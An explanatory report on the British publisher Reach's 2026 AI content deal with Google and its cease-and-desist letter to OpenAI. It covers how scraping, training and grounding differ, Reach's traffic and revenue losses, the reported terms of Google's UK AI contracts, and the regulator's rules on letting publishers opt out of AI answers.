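# Reach's Google AI deal and its cease-and-desist letter to OpenAI

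## What did Reach announce and say in October 2026?

Reach is the British publisher of the Mirror, the Express and many regional newspapers and websites. On 13 October 2026 it announced that Google would pay for rights to its news content. Its chief executive, Piers North, later presented the roughly two-year deal as a model for partnerships with other AI companies. He also said that Reach had sent a cease-and-desist letter to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over scraping, the automated copying of web pages. A cease-and-desist letter is a demand to stop an allegedly unlawful act and is not a court order.

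Reach has an AI deal with Google and has sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter, although both companies run products that can answer a reader's question using the same newspaper article.

Reach has more than 120 brands, including the Daily Star, the Manchester Evening News and BelfastLive, according to Decision Marketing's *Reach brings in GenAI tool to combat Google Overviews*. Most of what they put online is free to read, so software can access it as easily as people can. North was the company's chief revenue officer before he took over from Jim Mullen as chief executive at the end of March 2025. The Media Leader, a trade title that interviewed him in October 2025, described him as a practitioner of realpolitik, which is a fair description given that he signed a deal with Google while threatening OpenAI.

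Reach gets a good part of its audience through Google's search engine and news feeds. Google also has its own AI models, called Gemini. OpenAI is mainly an AI company, and Reach has never depended on it for readers in the same way.

### What happens to a Mirror story

Three processes come up whenever publishers and AI companies argue, and people often confuse them. Suppose the Mirror publishes a story online at nine on a Monday morning that train drivers will strike on Friday.

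The first step is scraping. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, requests the story's address just as a reader's browser would, and the Mirror's server sends the page. The software discards the menus and advertisements and stores the headline and text with the address and the time. This takes a moment and can happen without anyone at the Mirror noticing. Search engines have always worked this way, so scraping isn't specific to AI, and the important part is where the copy goes next.

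A publisher can post a notice on its site asking crawlers to stay away, but it cannot block them. Press Gazette, which covers the British news trade, reported that AI scrapers from OpenAI and others had "deluged" the website Trusted Reviews despite its repeated attempts to stop them.

The AI company may use the copy for training, which happens before any member of the public types a question. It adds the strike story to a huge collection of documents and uses the collection to adjust a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text. For each stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. After "train drivers will walk out on", it might give "Friday" a probability of 2%. The Mirror printed "Friday", so the training software changes each of the model's internal numbers by a tiny amount to make that word slightly more likely next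 time. The software repeats this word by word through the whole collection.

Training produces a set of numbers, not a stored copy of the article that an engineer could retrieve, though a model can sometimes reproduce passages word for word, particularly ones that appear many times in the training data. The numbers don't change until somebody trains the model further, so if the drivers call off the strike on Wednesday, the model on its own can't reflect that.

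Grounding lets a chatbot answer questions using current web pages. For example, a user might ask whether the trains are running on Friday. The software around the model searches an index, picks a handful of pages, fetches their current text and passes it to the model with the question. The model composes an answer from that text, often with a link to the page. This doesn't change the model's internal numbers. If another user asks an hour later, the software repeats these steps, so if the Mirror has corrected its story in the meantime, the answer can reflect the correction.

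News publishers have more to sell for grounding than for training, although training dominates public argument about AI and copyright. A current strike story may be among the few pages anywhere with the right answer to a user's question, while an old one is a tiny fraction of the text used for training. When OpenAI began signing newspapers, current reporting was part of what it obtained. Enders Analysis' *AI, press and licensing* (2024) describes those first deals as providing ChatGPT with up-to-date, accurate news in a range of territories and languages. Two years later, Tobitt's *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (2026) recorded that AI deals commonly let the AI company use a publisher's content as a reference point for user queries, and commonly give the publisher technology to build its own products.

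Grounding is also easier to meter, because somebody can count and price each answer that draws on the Mirror. In training, the strike story slightly changes the model's numbers once, then has a tiny, untraceable share in everything the model produces, so there are no separate uses to count.

### "Courtship and courts"

Reach had been dealing with AI companies for some time before October. It had adopted DeeperDive, an answer engine from the advertising technology company Taboola, on sites including the Express and the Daily Star. DeeperDive sits on a publisher's pages and answers readers' questions from the publisher's own content. By April 2026, up to one in six users were using it on the publishers' sites that had introduced it, according to Tobitt (2026) in *AI answer engine drives more effective advertising at Reach and Independent*. The technology works much like a chatbot answering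 from the strike story, but the commercial effect is nearly the opposite, because the reader stays on Reach's page and Reach can still show an advertisement.

Around the end of February 2026, Reach announced what it counted as its first AI deal. Amazon agreed to pay each time its voice assistant Alexa or its Nova AI model used Reach content. Because the deal is usage-based, Reach earns less if Alexa's users rarely ask about the news and more if they ask often. Payment per use best suits grounding, for the reason given above, but the public description of the deal does not make clear whether Amazon may also train on the articles.

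Days later, on 3 March, North said in an interview that Reach's approach to AI companies would be a "mixture of courtship and courts", as Tobitt (2026) reported the next day in *Reach CEO Piers North says AI approach ‘mixture of courtship and courts’*. He said he had had "good conversations" with Google and Meta, while others were less receptive. Reach had hired consultants on the American West Coast to be nearer to the people it wanted to talk to.

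He said the other AI companies needed to "lean in" to a conversation or else respect the "do not step on the grass" signs that Reach puts on its content. He wanted a "value exchange" for whatever they acquired or scraped, and argued that paying was in their own interest because their systems still need a supply of information and analysis to be accurate. That last argument applies more to grounding than to training, and is strongest for recent events and for local events that few other newsrooms covered.

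Tobitt also reported, without naming a source, that Reach was considering legal action against OpenAI. So the quarrel was at least seven months old by the time of the Google announcement.

North admitted in the same interview that scrapers can ignore the signs on the grass. Reach also syndicates and licenses its articles to other outlets, so when its reporting turns up in a chatbot's answer, Reach may not know where the AI company got it. In the running example, another website may carry the Mirror's strike story under licence, and a crawler may copy it from there without touching a Reach server. This matters because anyone accusing a company of scraping has to know what it copied and from where.

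In late February, the BBC, Sky News, the Telegraph, the Guardian and the Financial Times had launched SPUR, a group meant to set standard industry terms for AI scraping and payment. Reach was negotiating for itself when North told staff that it was talking to the group. He said he was broadly supportive, but wanted to know what Reach would get back if membership required money or staff.

In July he told investors that Reach was assuming its traffic from Google was "unlikely to recover", as VideoWeek (2026) reported from the half-year results. The prospect of less traffic may have made a payment from Google more attractive, though it could equally have soured relations between the two companies.

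By then Google was offering AI deals to publishers across the British press. In August, Ponsford (2026) described such deals in *The prisoner's dilemma* as short-term cash and some traffic, and asked whether publishers were giving up the industry's future in return. The title refers to a standard problem in game theory: each player does better by taking the offer whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if they had all refused. Reach's signature in October was therefore one of several, and North's description of the deal as a model should be read in the context of a programme that Google already had and was recruiting publishers to join.

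### The announcement of 13 October

The trade magazine InPublishing reported the news on 13 October, and Abu-Fadel (2026) summarised it the next day in *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content*. Her account is second-hand and was edited from an AI system's draft, so its quotations deserve more trust than the exact wording of its paraphrases.

The deal covers news content across Reach's portfolio in the UK and Ireland. It is part of Google's News AI pilot, a programme of paid partnerships with news publishers for content rights and AI experiments. Hayley Cochrane, Google's director of news partnerships for the UK and Northern Europe, said that Google would "pay for enhanced content rights" while testing AI features and looking for ways to build engaged audiences. By contrast, Tobitt observed, when Google announced its first AI deals with publishers in December 2025,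 it talked about building on existing commercial partnerships rather than licensing.

North said that Reach's real-time reporting, local knowledge and decades of archives were valuable to AI companies trying to distinguish their products. He said Reach was "pleased to work with those companies who recognise this value." He didn't name any company that fails to recognise it in the remarks Abu-Fadel relays, but after March most people in the trade would have thought of OpenAI.

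Reach and Google gave no price or contract length; the figure of about two years was not in the announcement. They did not say how the payments work, whether Google pays before or after it uses an article, or whether the amount varies with use, as it does with Amazon. They did not list the titles covered or identify the features they would test, and they did not commit to releasing those features to the public. They also did not mention Gemini or the two places in Google Search where AI-written answers already appear: AI Overviews, which sit above the links, and AI Mode, which works as a conversation.

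Some of this is ordinary commercial secrecy, but figures do sometimes emerge. Meta, for example, pays News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year to use its content in AI products. No comparable figure is public for Reach and Google, so an outsider cannot tell whether Google is paying a substantial amount for journalism or a modest amount for goodwill.

### The model and the letter

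In later remarks, North went beyond the announcement by describing the Google deal as a pattern for others and mentioning the letter to OpenAI. The substance of these remarks is clear enough, but their exact wording is not firmly recorded, so it would be unwise to rest an argument on a particular word.

North presented the deal as a model, but it is unclear which part another company would copy. The disclosed parts are payment for rights, some joint experiments and a fairly short term. Reach already had a different model in its Amazon deal, under which Amazon pays for each use. A rival AI company could not learn from the announcement what Google pays or what Google may do with the articles, so it would have to ask North.

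Reach sent OpenAI a cease-and-desist letter about scraping, but the text is not public, and neither are its date, its legal grounds or any deadline for compliance. No public reply from OpenAI has come to light. Scraping means copying content, whatever it is then used for, so Reach could be objecting to articles that OpenAI collected years ago for training, to pages that ChatGPT fetches today to ground its answers, or to both. OpenAI could quickly comply with a demand to stop fetching pages, but undoing training would be much harder because an individual article is not stored in any one place in the model.

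OpenAI pays some publishers, including the Financial Times and News Corp, so it does not refuse on principle what North is asking for. Publishers in a dispute with OpenAI can also still sign a contract with it. Tobitt reported in June 2026 that the Brazilian newspaper Folha had sued OpenAI, announced a separate deal with Google, and shortly afterwards settled the lawsuit by signing an agreement with OpenAI. Reach also has a Google deal and a grievance against OpenAI, but it is publicly known only to have written a letter, not to have sued.

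Knowing when Reach sent the letter would help us judge how seriously to take it. If Reach sent it in the spring, when it was reportedly weighing legal action, then months passed without a publicly known claim, and OpenAI may have concluded that none was coming. If Reach sent it in October, just after signing with Google, the letter looks more like the start of a negotiation.

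## Why does Reach want money from AI companies?

For years Reach let Google copy its pages for free because Google sent it readers, and Reach earned money by showing them ads. AI-written answers draw on the same pages but give people less reason to visit them, so Reach now wants payment for the content itself. Its accounts only partly support this argument, because most of the revenue it has lost since 2024 came from print.

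### How a click earns money

Somebody in Leeds might search Google for "train strike Friday" and tap the Mirror's strike story. While the page loads, software auctions its advertising spaces, and the winning advertisements appear around the text. The trade calls this programmatic advertising. The reader pays nothing, and Reach gets a tiny sum for each page opened.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the Mirror earns a penny per page view and 2,000 people reach the story through Google, bringing in £20. Google then adds an AI Overview giving the day of the strike and the lines affected. If 800 of those people read only the overview, the Mirror gets 1,200 views and £12, though the story cost just as much to write. Reach also loses the chance that those 800 people would open a second article or sign up for a newsletter.

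Google also sends readers through Discover, a feed of articles that appears by default on Android phones and in Google's app, which people scroll through without typing a question. Tobitt reported that by 2024 Discover sent Reach more readers than any other single source. It favoured first-person pieces, lifestyle articles and sport other than football, and was weaker for hard news, so the strike story would depend more on Search. Only about a fifth of Reach's traffic comes to its sites directly.

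Reach divides its digital revenue into indirect and direct revenue. Indirect revenue comes from programmatic advertising on its own sites and from social platforms. Direct revenue comes from dealing with advertisers, agencies or consumers, and includes subscriptions. A lost click mainly reduces indirect revenue.

### What Reach has lost

Reach's revenue fell just under 4%, from £538.6m in 2024 to £518.4m in 2025, according to AJ Bell's *Mirror publisher Reach swings to loss in 2025, cuts costs further*. Profit still rose about 2% to £104.7m, which North attributed to "decisive action on costs" in Reach's *Annual Results for year ended 31 December 2025* (2026).

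That is adjusted operating profit, which leaves out large unusual items. With everything included, Reach made a pre-tax loss of £165.9m, because it took an impairment charge of £222.8m. An impairment lowers the recorded value of a company's assets, so no cash left the business. Reach took the charge because it now expected less digital revenue, in large part because of falling traffic from Google.

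For the first half of 2026, Reach (2026) reported revenue down 9.0% to £232.9m and digital revenue down 11.4% to £54.2m. In pounds, print lost much more than digital in both periods:

| Change on a year earlier | Print revenue | Digital revenue | All revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about −£18.7m (−4.6%) | −£1.1m (−0.9%) | −£20.2m (−3.7%) |
| First half of 2026 | −£16.1m (−8.3%) | −£6.9m (−11.4%) | −£23.1m (−9.0%) |

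Reach's online business worsened sharply from late 2025. Page views were down only 1% in the year to date at the October 2025 trading update, which Tobitt (2025) covered in *Slow digital growth sees Reach revenue fall in third quarter*. They ended the year down 8%, which implies a fall of roughly a quarter in the last three months. Digital revenue still grew by 2.1% in the third quarter because income from social platforms made up for weaker advertising on Reach's own sites, but it fell by 8.1% in the first quarter of 2026 and by 14.5% in the second.

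Over that half-year, visits from Google dropped by 55% and page views by 40%. Digital revenue fell far less because revenue per thousand page views rose by 49%. PPC Land's *Reach halves dividend to 1.44p as Google referrals cut 55% of traffic* (2026) attributes this rise to better prices for Reach's remaining advertising space or a move towards more valuable formats such as video.

Dividing all of Reach's digital revenue by its page views gives a rise of about 48%, almost exactly what Reach reported. The measure therefore probably includes money Reach earned elsewhere, such as on YouTube or Facebook, and would go up when page views fell even if advertisers paid no more per page.

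The other published figures support this. Programmatic advertising on Reach's own sites brought in £18m in the half-year, roughly a third of digital revenue. Total indirect revenue was £31.3m, so about £13m came from other companies' platforms. Reach said that revenue earned off its own sites had grown by more than 90%, so it was at most about £7m a year earlier. Indirect revenue was about £37m then, which leaves about £30m from advertising on Reach's own sites. That revenue has therefore fallen by around 40%, in line with page views.

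This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and it assumes that Reach counts nearly all its off-site income as indirect revenue. If it is right, Reach's own pages lost about £12m in six months, and growth on other companies' platforms offset half of that loss. Reach has no more control over YouTube's or Facebook's choices than over Google's.

### How much of the loss is due to AI?

AI summaries have very little to do with the print losses. In October 2025, Reach was heading for its fifth straight year of falling revenue. It sold 22% fewer newspapers in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a steeper fall than the usual 17% to 20%. Reach blamed the difference on higher cover prices and the cost of living. The higher prices limited the fall in circulation revenue to 6.6%, while print advertising fell by 11.1%.

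The advertising market is a weaker explanation for the digital losses, although Reach's finance chief, Darren Fisher, complained of an unhelpful economy. ITV (2026), the commercial broadcaster, reported that its total advertising revenue fell 8% in the third quarter of 2026 but only 1% over the first nine months, so it must have grown in the first half, when Reach's digital revenue was shrinking. The comparison is loose, because television commercials and programmatic advertisements are different markets and ITV had the football World Cup, but advertisers in general don't seem to have stopped spending. Reach had also chosen to move away from small local advertisers. Without its local business, its direct revenue would have grown by 6.0% instead of falling by 3.9%.

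Reach's traffic from Google Discover fell by almost 50% in the second half of 2025. In March 2026 North told Tobitt that traffic from Google Search was "relatively stable", and that Reach had always got much less traffic from Search than from Discover. AI Overviews are part of Search, so they can't have taken most of the readers Reach had lost by then.

North said that nobody outside Google knew why traffic from Discover had fallen so far, "because we don't get to see the workings out". He suspected Google's "realignment around the AI world" and noted that Google was favouring the discussion site Reddit. The analytics company Marfeel had found that YouTube videos and posts from X appeared to be taking space in Discover that used to go to news publishers. If so, Reach might be losing readers of the strike story to AI summaries but readers of a lifestyle column to videos.

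*Reach's Northern giants suffer steep audience falls* (Prolific North, 2026) reports that some of Reach's biggest regional titles lost readers heavily while several belonging to Newsquest, a competing local publisher, grew. Google shows AI Overviews to both companies' readers, so something particular to Reach must have mattered, and its reliance on Discover is an obvious candidate. But *Reach is “At the Start” of Monetising Content in the AI Era* (Meier, 2026) cites data from Ozone, an advertising alliance of publishers, showing that the supply of advertising space in the UK and US fell by 40% in the second quarter of 2026. Reach's page views fell by the same percentage, so it was not alone in its decline.

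British publishers have complained about AI Overviews to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the regulator that has since set rules for Google's use of their work. Reach argues that readers often settle for the summary and never visit the site, according to Digital Watch's *UK publishers fear Google AI summaries hit revenues*. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, told regulators that click-through rates, the share of people who see a link and click on it, had fallen by up to 89%. If 20 in every 100 people used to click, an 89% fall would leave about two.

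Google replied that search traffic was stable year on year and that AI Overviews give people more chances to find good links. Both sides could be right about their own numbers. DMG's figure is a worst case, and clicks could fall that steeply on some searches while total visits fell much less. If Google was counting clicks to every kind of website, its total could hold steady while news sites lost clicks to Reddit. But North's remark in March about stable search traffic is awkward for Reach's case because it is so similar to Google's claim.

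AI Overviews have probably cost Reach some readers, and its position may have worsened since March, but no public figure separates those losses from the rest. Evidence up to the end of 2025 points mostly to Discover as the cause of the decline. This weakens the claim that AI summaries were responsible, but does little to weaken the claim that an AI company should pay for articles it uses, which would hold even if Reach's traffic were growing.

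### Fewer articles, more subscribers

Reach used to set its reporters page-view targets and urge them to file several stories a day. In July 2026, North said Reach's future would be "less about volume" and more about original content (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach moves away from ‘volume’ as traffic, revenue and share price plunge*). Publishing many cheap articles made more sense when Discover might send a large audience to any of them.

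One replacement is subscriptions. The Manchester Evening News began charging for some articles in late November 2025, and by August 2026 Reach had 50,000 paying digital subscribers across 19 brands (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach hits 50,000 paid subscribers in under nine months*). It is aiming for 75,000 by the end of the year. Much of the content, including breaking news, stays free, so the strike story would still depend on advertising.

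Most titles cost £4.99 a month, although Mirror+ costs £3.99 and Express Premium £6.99. At £4.99, 50,000 subscribers would bring in about £3m a year before discounts. That is a respectable start after nine months, but Reach's digital revenue fell by more than twice that amount in the first half of 2026.

Reach has also cut staff. In September 2026, some reports gave the number of editorial jobs being cut as 220 and others as 160, because Reach planned to cut about 220 existing jobs and create 60 new ones, a net loss of about 160 (Tobitt, 2026, *Reach to cut editorial team by further 160 jobs*). The larger number is the better measure of how many current posts would go, since a reporter who loses one may not get, or want, a new role in subscriptions or long-form video. Reach also proposed closing three websites, Kent Live, Aberdeen Live and Galway Beo, where it was not the dominant local publisher.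 These cuts followed about 200 editorial redundancies in 2025.

AI licensing is Reach's newest source of income. North expects three kinds of deal: large ones with the biggest AI companies, smaller ones with businesses such as a financial information provider that Reach already supplies, and automated marketplaces such as Tollbit, where an AI company pays a small fee each time it uses an article. In July he described marketplace revenue as "very, very small at the moment". He also told investors that Reach was working to close deals with other major platforms in the second half of the year, and the Google announcement followed in October.

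### What a Google deal might be worth

Reach's fee is undisclosed, but the Guardian and the Financial Times reportedly earn single-figure millions a year from Google's AI deals. A fee of £1m to £9m a year would be about 0.2% to 1.7% of Reach's 2025 revenue. That revenue was £20.2m lower than the year before, so the fee would have made up between a twentieth and a little under half of the fall. Reach's fee may be outside this range, because Google may value a large popular and regional publisher quite differently from a financial newspaper.

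The sum is more significant relative to profit, because Reach has already paid for the journalism and would keep nearly all of any fee. A fee of £1m to £9m is about 1% to 9% of its adjusted operating profit for 2025. Cash matters to Reach at the moment because it must pay £57m into its pension schemes in 2026 and again in 2027, before the payments drop to about £15m in 2028 and then end. In July it halved its interim dividend, and its shares fell by nearly a quarter, leaving the company worth £144m. A two-year deal signed in October 2026 would bring in money during 2027, the last year of the £57m pension payments, though that timing may not have been planned.

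Even so, a fee of that size wouldn't pay for the newsroom jobs that Reach is cutting. Its labour costs in the first half of 2026 were equivalent to about £64,000 a year per employee. At that rate, 160 jobs cost about £10m a year, slightly more than the top of the range, though editorial staff may cost more or less than the average.

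## What does Google pay for, and on what terms?

Google says it pays Reach for "enhanced content rights", a phrase neither company has publicly defined. The fullest account of Google's UK contracts comes from people who spoke anonymously to Press Gazette in the summer of 2026. They described the deals in general and did not discuss Reach, so any claim that its contract has the same terms is an inference. The inference is fairly good, because Reach joined the same programme in the UK ten weeks after their account appeared.

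### From nine named partners to 400 publications

Google launched the News AI pilot on 10 December 2025. *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, by the Google executives Stein and Zaidi (2025), names nine of the first partners, including the Guardian, Der Spiegel and The Washington Post. The partners would help test audio briefings, as well as AI-written article overviews that appear on a publisher's Google News page. According to PPC Land, the search consultant Glenn Gabe spotted the overviews on The Washington Post's page a day after the launch.

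In the same post, Google named four organisations, including the Associated Press, that would supply real-time information for its Gemini app. AAP (2025), the Australian news agency, had announced a similar deal that August. Those feeds are clearly for grounding. Google described the pilot's purpose more vaguely, as exploring how AI could help attract "more engaged audiences".

The Financial Times joined in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jon Slade, told a conference that the deal meant "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects" and admitted that nobody yet knew precisely where it would lead. At the same conference, Sulina Connal, who runs Google's news partnerships in Europe, promised both "a slightly more scaled approach" and "more focused deals" (Tobitt, 2026, *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*).

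More than 200 publications had signed up by August. The total reached 400 on 15 October, two days after Reach's announcement, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). The additions included CNN, Axios, Forbes and some American local newsrooms. One company can own many publications. If Google counted each of Reach's 120 or so brands separately, Reach alone could account for over half of the growth since August.

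### What the rights could cover

At the launch, Google said it paid for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs". By August, its spokesperson was describing the purchase as enhanced content rights and specialised delivery.

A display right is permission to show somebody's work. Google has long shown a headline, a link and a line or two of text with each news story, so an extended display right presumably lets it show more. Google has bought similar rights in the European Union, where a 2019 copyright directive lets search engines use "very short extracts" of news but gives publishers rights over longer previews. The directive doesn't define either. Connal (2023), in *Google licenses content from news publishers under the EU Copyright Directive*, counted agreements covering more than 1,500 publications in 15 countries. Google based its offers for longer previews partly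 on how often it displayed a news site and how much ad revenue it earned on the pages concerned. The directive applies in Ireland, where Reach also publishes, but not in the UK.

An ordinary search result for the Mirror's strike story might show the headline and half a sentence. A longer preview could add the day, the train lines affected and the reason for the dispute, which is all many readers want. Letting Google "display" more of an article can therefore reduce visits to the publisher's site, even if Google never trains a model on it.

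An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software request data from another's in an agreed format. Google could use one to receive the strike story's headline, text, author and time of publication directly, and then a correction as soon as the Mirror issued one, instead of waiting for a crawler to find the page and extract the text. Google's crawler can already reach articles that are free to read, so for those an API would mostly save time and reduce errors. It would be worth more for subscriber-only stories or for archives that Reach has never put online. North specifically mentioned the archives when he announced the deal, but neither company has said that Google will get a feed of them.

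"Enhanced content rights" sounds broader than the right to display articles, and may be. The rights allow Google to develop new AI features, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *CNN, Axios and other publishers join Google’s AI news program* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Finds Links To Expand News Pilot Beyond 400 Publications* (2026) has nearly the same wording. Developing a feature could mean designing a new kind of card for the news app and filling it with Reach's articles, or training a model on them.

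Google became more specific in a help page for publishers, which Schwartz (2026), in *Google News GAI Features*, summarised in December. Licensed journalism from the pilot and from Google's older News Showcase programme supports three features:

- Story previews list the main points of popular articles at the top of a publisher's Google News page, on desktop computers only.
- Audio briefings talk through the day's stories in the Google News app and link to the articles they cite.
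- Multimedia cards combine a publisher's reporting and pictures with AI-generated infographics in the app's personalised feed.

The strike story could thus become a few bullet points, a minute of audio or a map of the affected lines, each with a link to the Mirror. All three features are in Google News. But Google's help page describes products, and a contract can grant rights well beyond those.

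### The terms reported for UK publishers

Press Gazette's sources say the UK contracts do go further. The middle column below gives what Ponsford reported in August about the deals in general, mostly from unnamed sources.

| Term | Google and Reach on the record | Reported of UK deals | Reach's own contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Google pays Reach | Single-figure millions a year for the Guardian and the FT | Amount unknown |
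| Permitted uses | "Enhanced content rights" and AI experiments | Training, grounding and AI Mode | Probably similar |
| Legal claims | Nothing | A no-sue clause | Probably similar |
| Length | Not in the announcement | Two years | About two years |
| Early exit | Nothing | 90 days' notice, according to one publisher | Unknown |
| Confidentiality | Nothing | A non-disclosure agreement | Probable, given how little either side has said |
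| Negotiation | Nothing | Take it or leave it | Unknown |

Reach's contract runs for two years, as in the reported terms, which is some evidence that it signed the standard version. But two-year contracts are common, so this is weak evidence that the other clauses match too.

The permitted uses probably matter most. With permission for both training and grounding, Google could use the strike story to improve Gemini and to answer questions about Friday's trains in AI Mode. Only 5% of AI Mode searches end in a click to a website, according to Buttle (2025) in *Google’s AI deals repeat Showcase playbook*. If 2,000 people each asked AI Mode one question about the strike, about 100 would click through to a site. Even if all 100 chose the Mirror, it would earn £1 at the invented rate of a penny per view, compared with £20 if all 2,000 had visited.

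The publisher's fee has to be weighed against that loss. But Google was already using news pages in its AI answers without paying, so a publisher may lose few additional readers by signing. In June 2026, the CMA ruled that publishers should be able to refuse AI uses without harming their search rankings. That gave Google more reason to buy permission, which publishers could now withhold. Ponsford warned that the ruling could become largely irrelevant if most publishers signed away the right to refuse.

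A no-sue clause is a promise not to bring legal claims against the other party. The scope of Google's clause is not public. It might cover only what Google does with articles during the contract, or also years of earlier copying. It might be limited to copyright claims, or include claims that Google has abused its dominance in search. Google had reason to want such promises when it launched the pilot, because Penske Media, the publisher of Rolling Stone, was suing it in the United States over AI Overviews, and the European Commission had opened an investigation into the same product.

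Reach might give up little by promising not to sue Google, because it could not afford the lawsuit. Jason Kint, who runs Digital Content Next, an American trade body for online publishers, told Ponsford that suing Google would mean "hundreds of millions of legal costs". Reach's stock market value was £144m in July. The promise would also stop Reach from joining a claim that somebody else had funded. The clause would presumably protect only Google, which would leave Reach free to threaten OpenAI.

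The two-year term gives a publisher income it can budget for and an early chance to ask for more, and it spares Google a long commitment. One source who advises major publishers on AI warned that Google might win the consumer AI market within two years and would then have no need to pay. When a contract ends, Google can stop fetching the Mirror's pages to ground its answers, but a model trained on them in 2027 will still carry their influence in 2029. Unless the contract forbids further use of that model, Google will keep benefiting from the pages after its payments end.

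The only source for the 90-day exit is a publisher that told Ponsford it planned to sign. The exit would be useful protection if, for example, AI Mode began taking readers much faster than expected. But if Google can also give notice, the publisher can never count on more than about three months' money. That would be about £250,000 to £2.2m on a fee of £1m to £9m a year, the range suggested by the Guardian and FT payments.

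Confidentiality helps Google pay publishers different amounts, because none of them can easily find out what the others got. A publisher may like it too, since a disappointing fee from Google, if it were known, would weaken its position in talks with Meta or OpenAI. Anyone who describes these contracts in detail may be breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the sources stay anonymous, and readers cannot check whether they had a reason to make the terms sound better or worse.

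Take-it-or-leave-it terms let Google sign hundreds of publications without negotiating with each one. They save a publisher legal fees, but give it no chance to remove terms such as the permission to train. The Financial Times may have had more room to negotiate. Slade spoke of "a long road" to the deal and said that Google had recognised what mattered to his company in a licence. Perhaps the FT got one of Connal's focused deals and later publishers got the scaled kind. North's "good conversations" with Google in March show that Reach and Google were talking long before October, but not that Reach changed any of the terms.

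### The earlier bargain: News Showcase

Google announced News Showcase on 1 October 2020 and pledged $1bn to publishers over three years. Meyer (2020), in *Why Google’s $1 billion deal with news publishers isn’t the end*, recounted that Google had spent most of the previous decade fighting publishers over whether it should pay to show snippets of their articles in Google News. In *Some first numbers on how News Showcase is working*, Google describes Showcase as a licensing programme that pays publishers to curate content. An editor at the Mirror, for instance, might pick a story about a strike for display in Google News, and the publisher would receive a fee for taking part.

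By Ponsford's account, Google paid national publishers and the bigger regional groups in the UK £1m or more a year to appear in "an obscure corner of Google News". Ponsford (2025) notes in *Google announces AI deals with publishers* that many in the industry concluded Google was really paying for goodwill and to discourage regulation. The best evidence for this is that Google paid most generously in Australia, where legislators were pressing it hardest. Australian publishers may have bargained harder because they had political support, but even then the price would have depended more on political pressure than on readers' interest in the product.

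Buttle, who has worked on publishers' dealings with technology platforms, argued within days of the pilot's launch that Google was repeating its Showcase scheme. He expected Google to pay a flat fee for minor features but benefit mainly from contract terms that secured content for its main products before regulators could intervene. No contract terms were public then, but the August report of access for training and AI Mode fits his prediction well. Google asked publishers for very little under Showcase, whereas in the AI contracts, if the sources are right, it asks for permission to use nearly everything they publish.

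Showcase also affects how much new money Reach is getting. Kint said that Google was offering AI deals to all its Showcase partners in the UK, and that a publisher whose annual budget relied on Showcase money might have to lay off journalists if it refused the new deal and lost the old one. When Press Gazette asked whether AI deals were replacing Showcase, Google's spokesperson said that it continued to renew Showcase agreements and had 2,800 participating publications in 33 countries. Individual British publishers could still lose their agreements. Most major UK publishers joined Showcase, so Reach probably did. To use invented figures, if Google now pays Reach £3m a year but has ended a £1m annual Showcase payment, Reach is £2m a year better off.

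### "Renting peace"

A source whom Ponsford described as having close knowledge of Google called the AI contracts "no-sue deals". The source said that they had no product value and that Google was "renting peace", so the payments would eventually stop. The payments would be small for Google, since £9m is about 0.04% of the £21.5bn that Ponsford gave as its UK advertising revenue in 2025.

Google argues that AI features can help people cope with too much information and decide which articles to open, and that good journalism improves its products. It went a little further in a June 2026 policy paper on AI regulation in America, saying that it was piloting partnerships with websites whose work "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI answers through grounding. Google left itself to judge which websites meet that description. *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange'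 with publishers* (Brooker, 2026) covered the paper, but its headline is rather stronger than Google's wording, which was that it was "exploring" new value-exchange models.

The same paper argued that training on publicly available web pages is lawful, but said developers should let website owners refuse. So Google publicly accepts a reason to pay for grounding but not for training. If its UK contracts do include training, that may be because Google is less sure of its position under British law and wants to remove the doubt.

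The dispute over whether this is a "licence" or a "no-sue deal" is therefore partly about labels. A copyright licence permits something that might otherwise be unlawful, so a publisher that licenses training has already given up the right to sue over it. An additional no-sue clause matters if it also covers copying already done or other kinds of claim. One publisher told Ponsford that Google was at least talking to publishers and trying to establish a legal basis for scraping, while other AI giants helped themselves. From that point of view, agreeing not to sue is respectable if the price is good.

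The pilot's growth is some evidence against the idea that Google only wants to avoid legal disputes. Small American newsrooms pose little legal threat, and Buttle had expected smaller publishers to be "left in the cold". Google may want their local reporting for its products, or it may want a long list of partners to show regulators. Payment by use would be better evidence that it values the journalism itself. In September, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) described a scheme that Google had been quietly expanding. The name "pay-per-value" suggests that fees depend on what the content contributes. Reach has not said that it is part of the scheme.

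Past deals give mixed evidence on whether the money will stop. Columbia Journalism Review described how Google and Facebook built up their payments to publishers before Google reduced its focus on journalism and Facebook withdrew. Yet Google renewed more than 50 Showcase agreements in Australia in 2025, five years after the programme began. Google seems willing to keep paying for a long time where it still has reason to fear governments or courts. When Reach's contract runs out, probably in late 2028, its position may therefore depend more on whether British publishers can still withhold their work from Google than on how many people listen to the audio briefings.

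## Can a UK publisher keep its work out of Google's AI answers?

A UK publisher can now refuse to let Google use its articles in AI answers and still appear in ordinary search results. Google began testing a way to do this in June 2026, and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has required it to offer one since 3 December. But Google doesn't have to pay publishers that allow this use, and those that sign its AI deals reportedly give up the right to refuse. Reach signed its deal about seven weeks before the rule took effect.

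### One crawl for two purposes

Google can use its crawler's copy of the Mirror's strike story both to list the story in search results and to ground an AI Overview about the strike. A publisher could always block the crawler, but that would also remove its pages from search. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) describes about eighteen months in which publishers had to accept the AI features or lose visibility in search.

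Google had two narrower controls, which it describes in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*. One, Google-Extended, lets a website keep its pages out of the training of Gemini models, but it did not keep them out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, which are part of Search. The Mirror could have used Google-Extended and still had its strike story summarised at the top of the results page.

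The other control limits snippets, the lines of text Google shows under a link. It also applies to AI Overviews, so a publisher could keep its text out of them by blocking snippets altogether. But its ordinary search results would then show little more than a headline, which gives people less reason to click.

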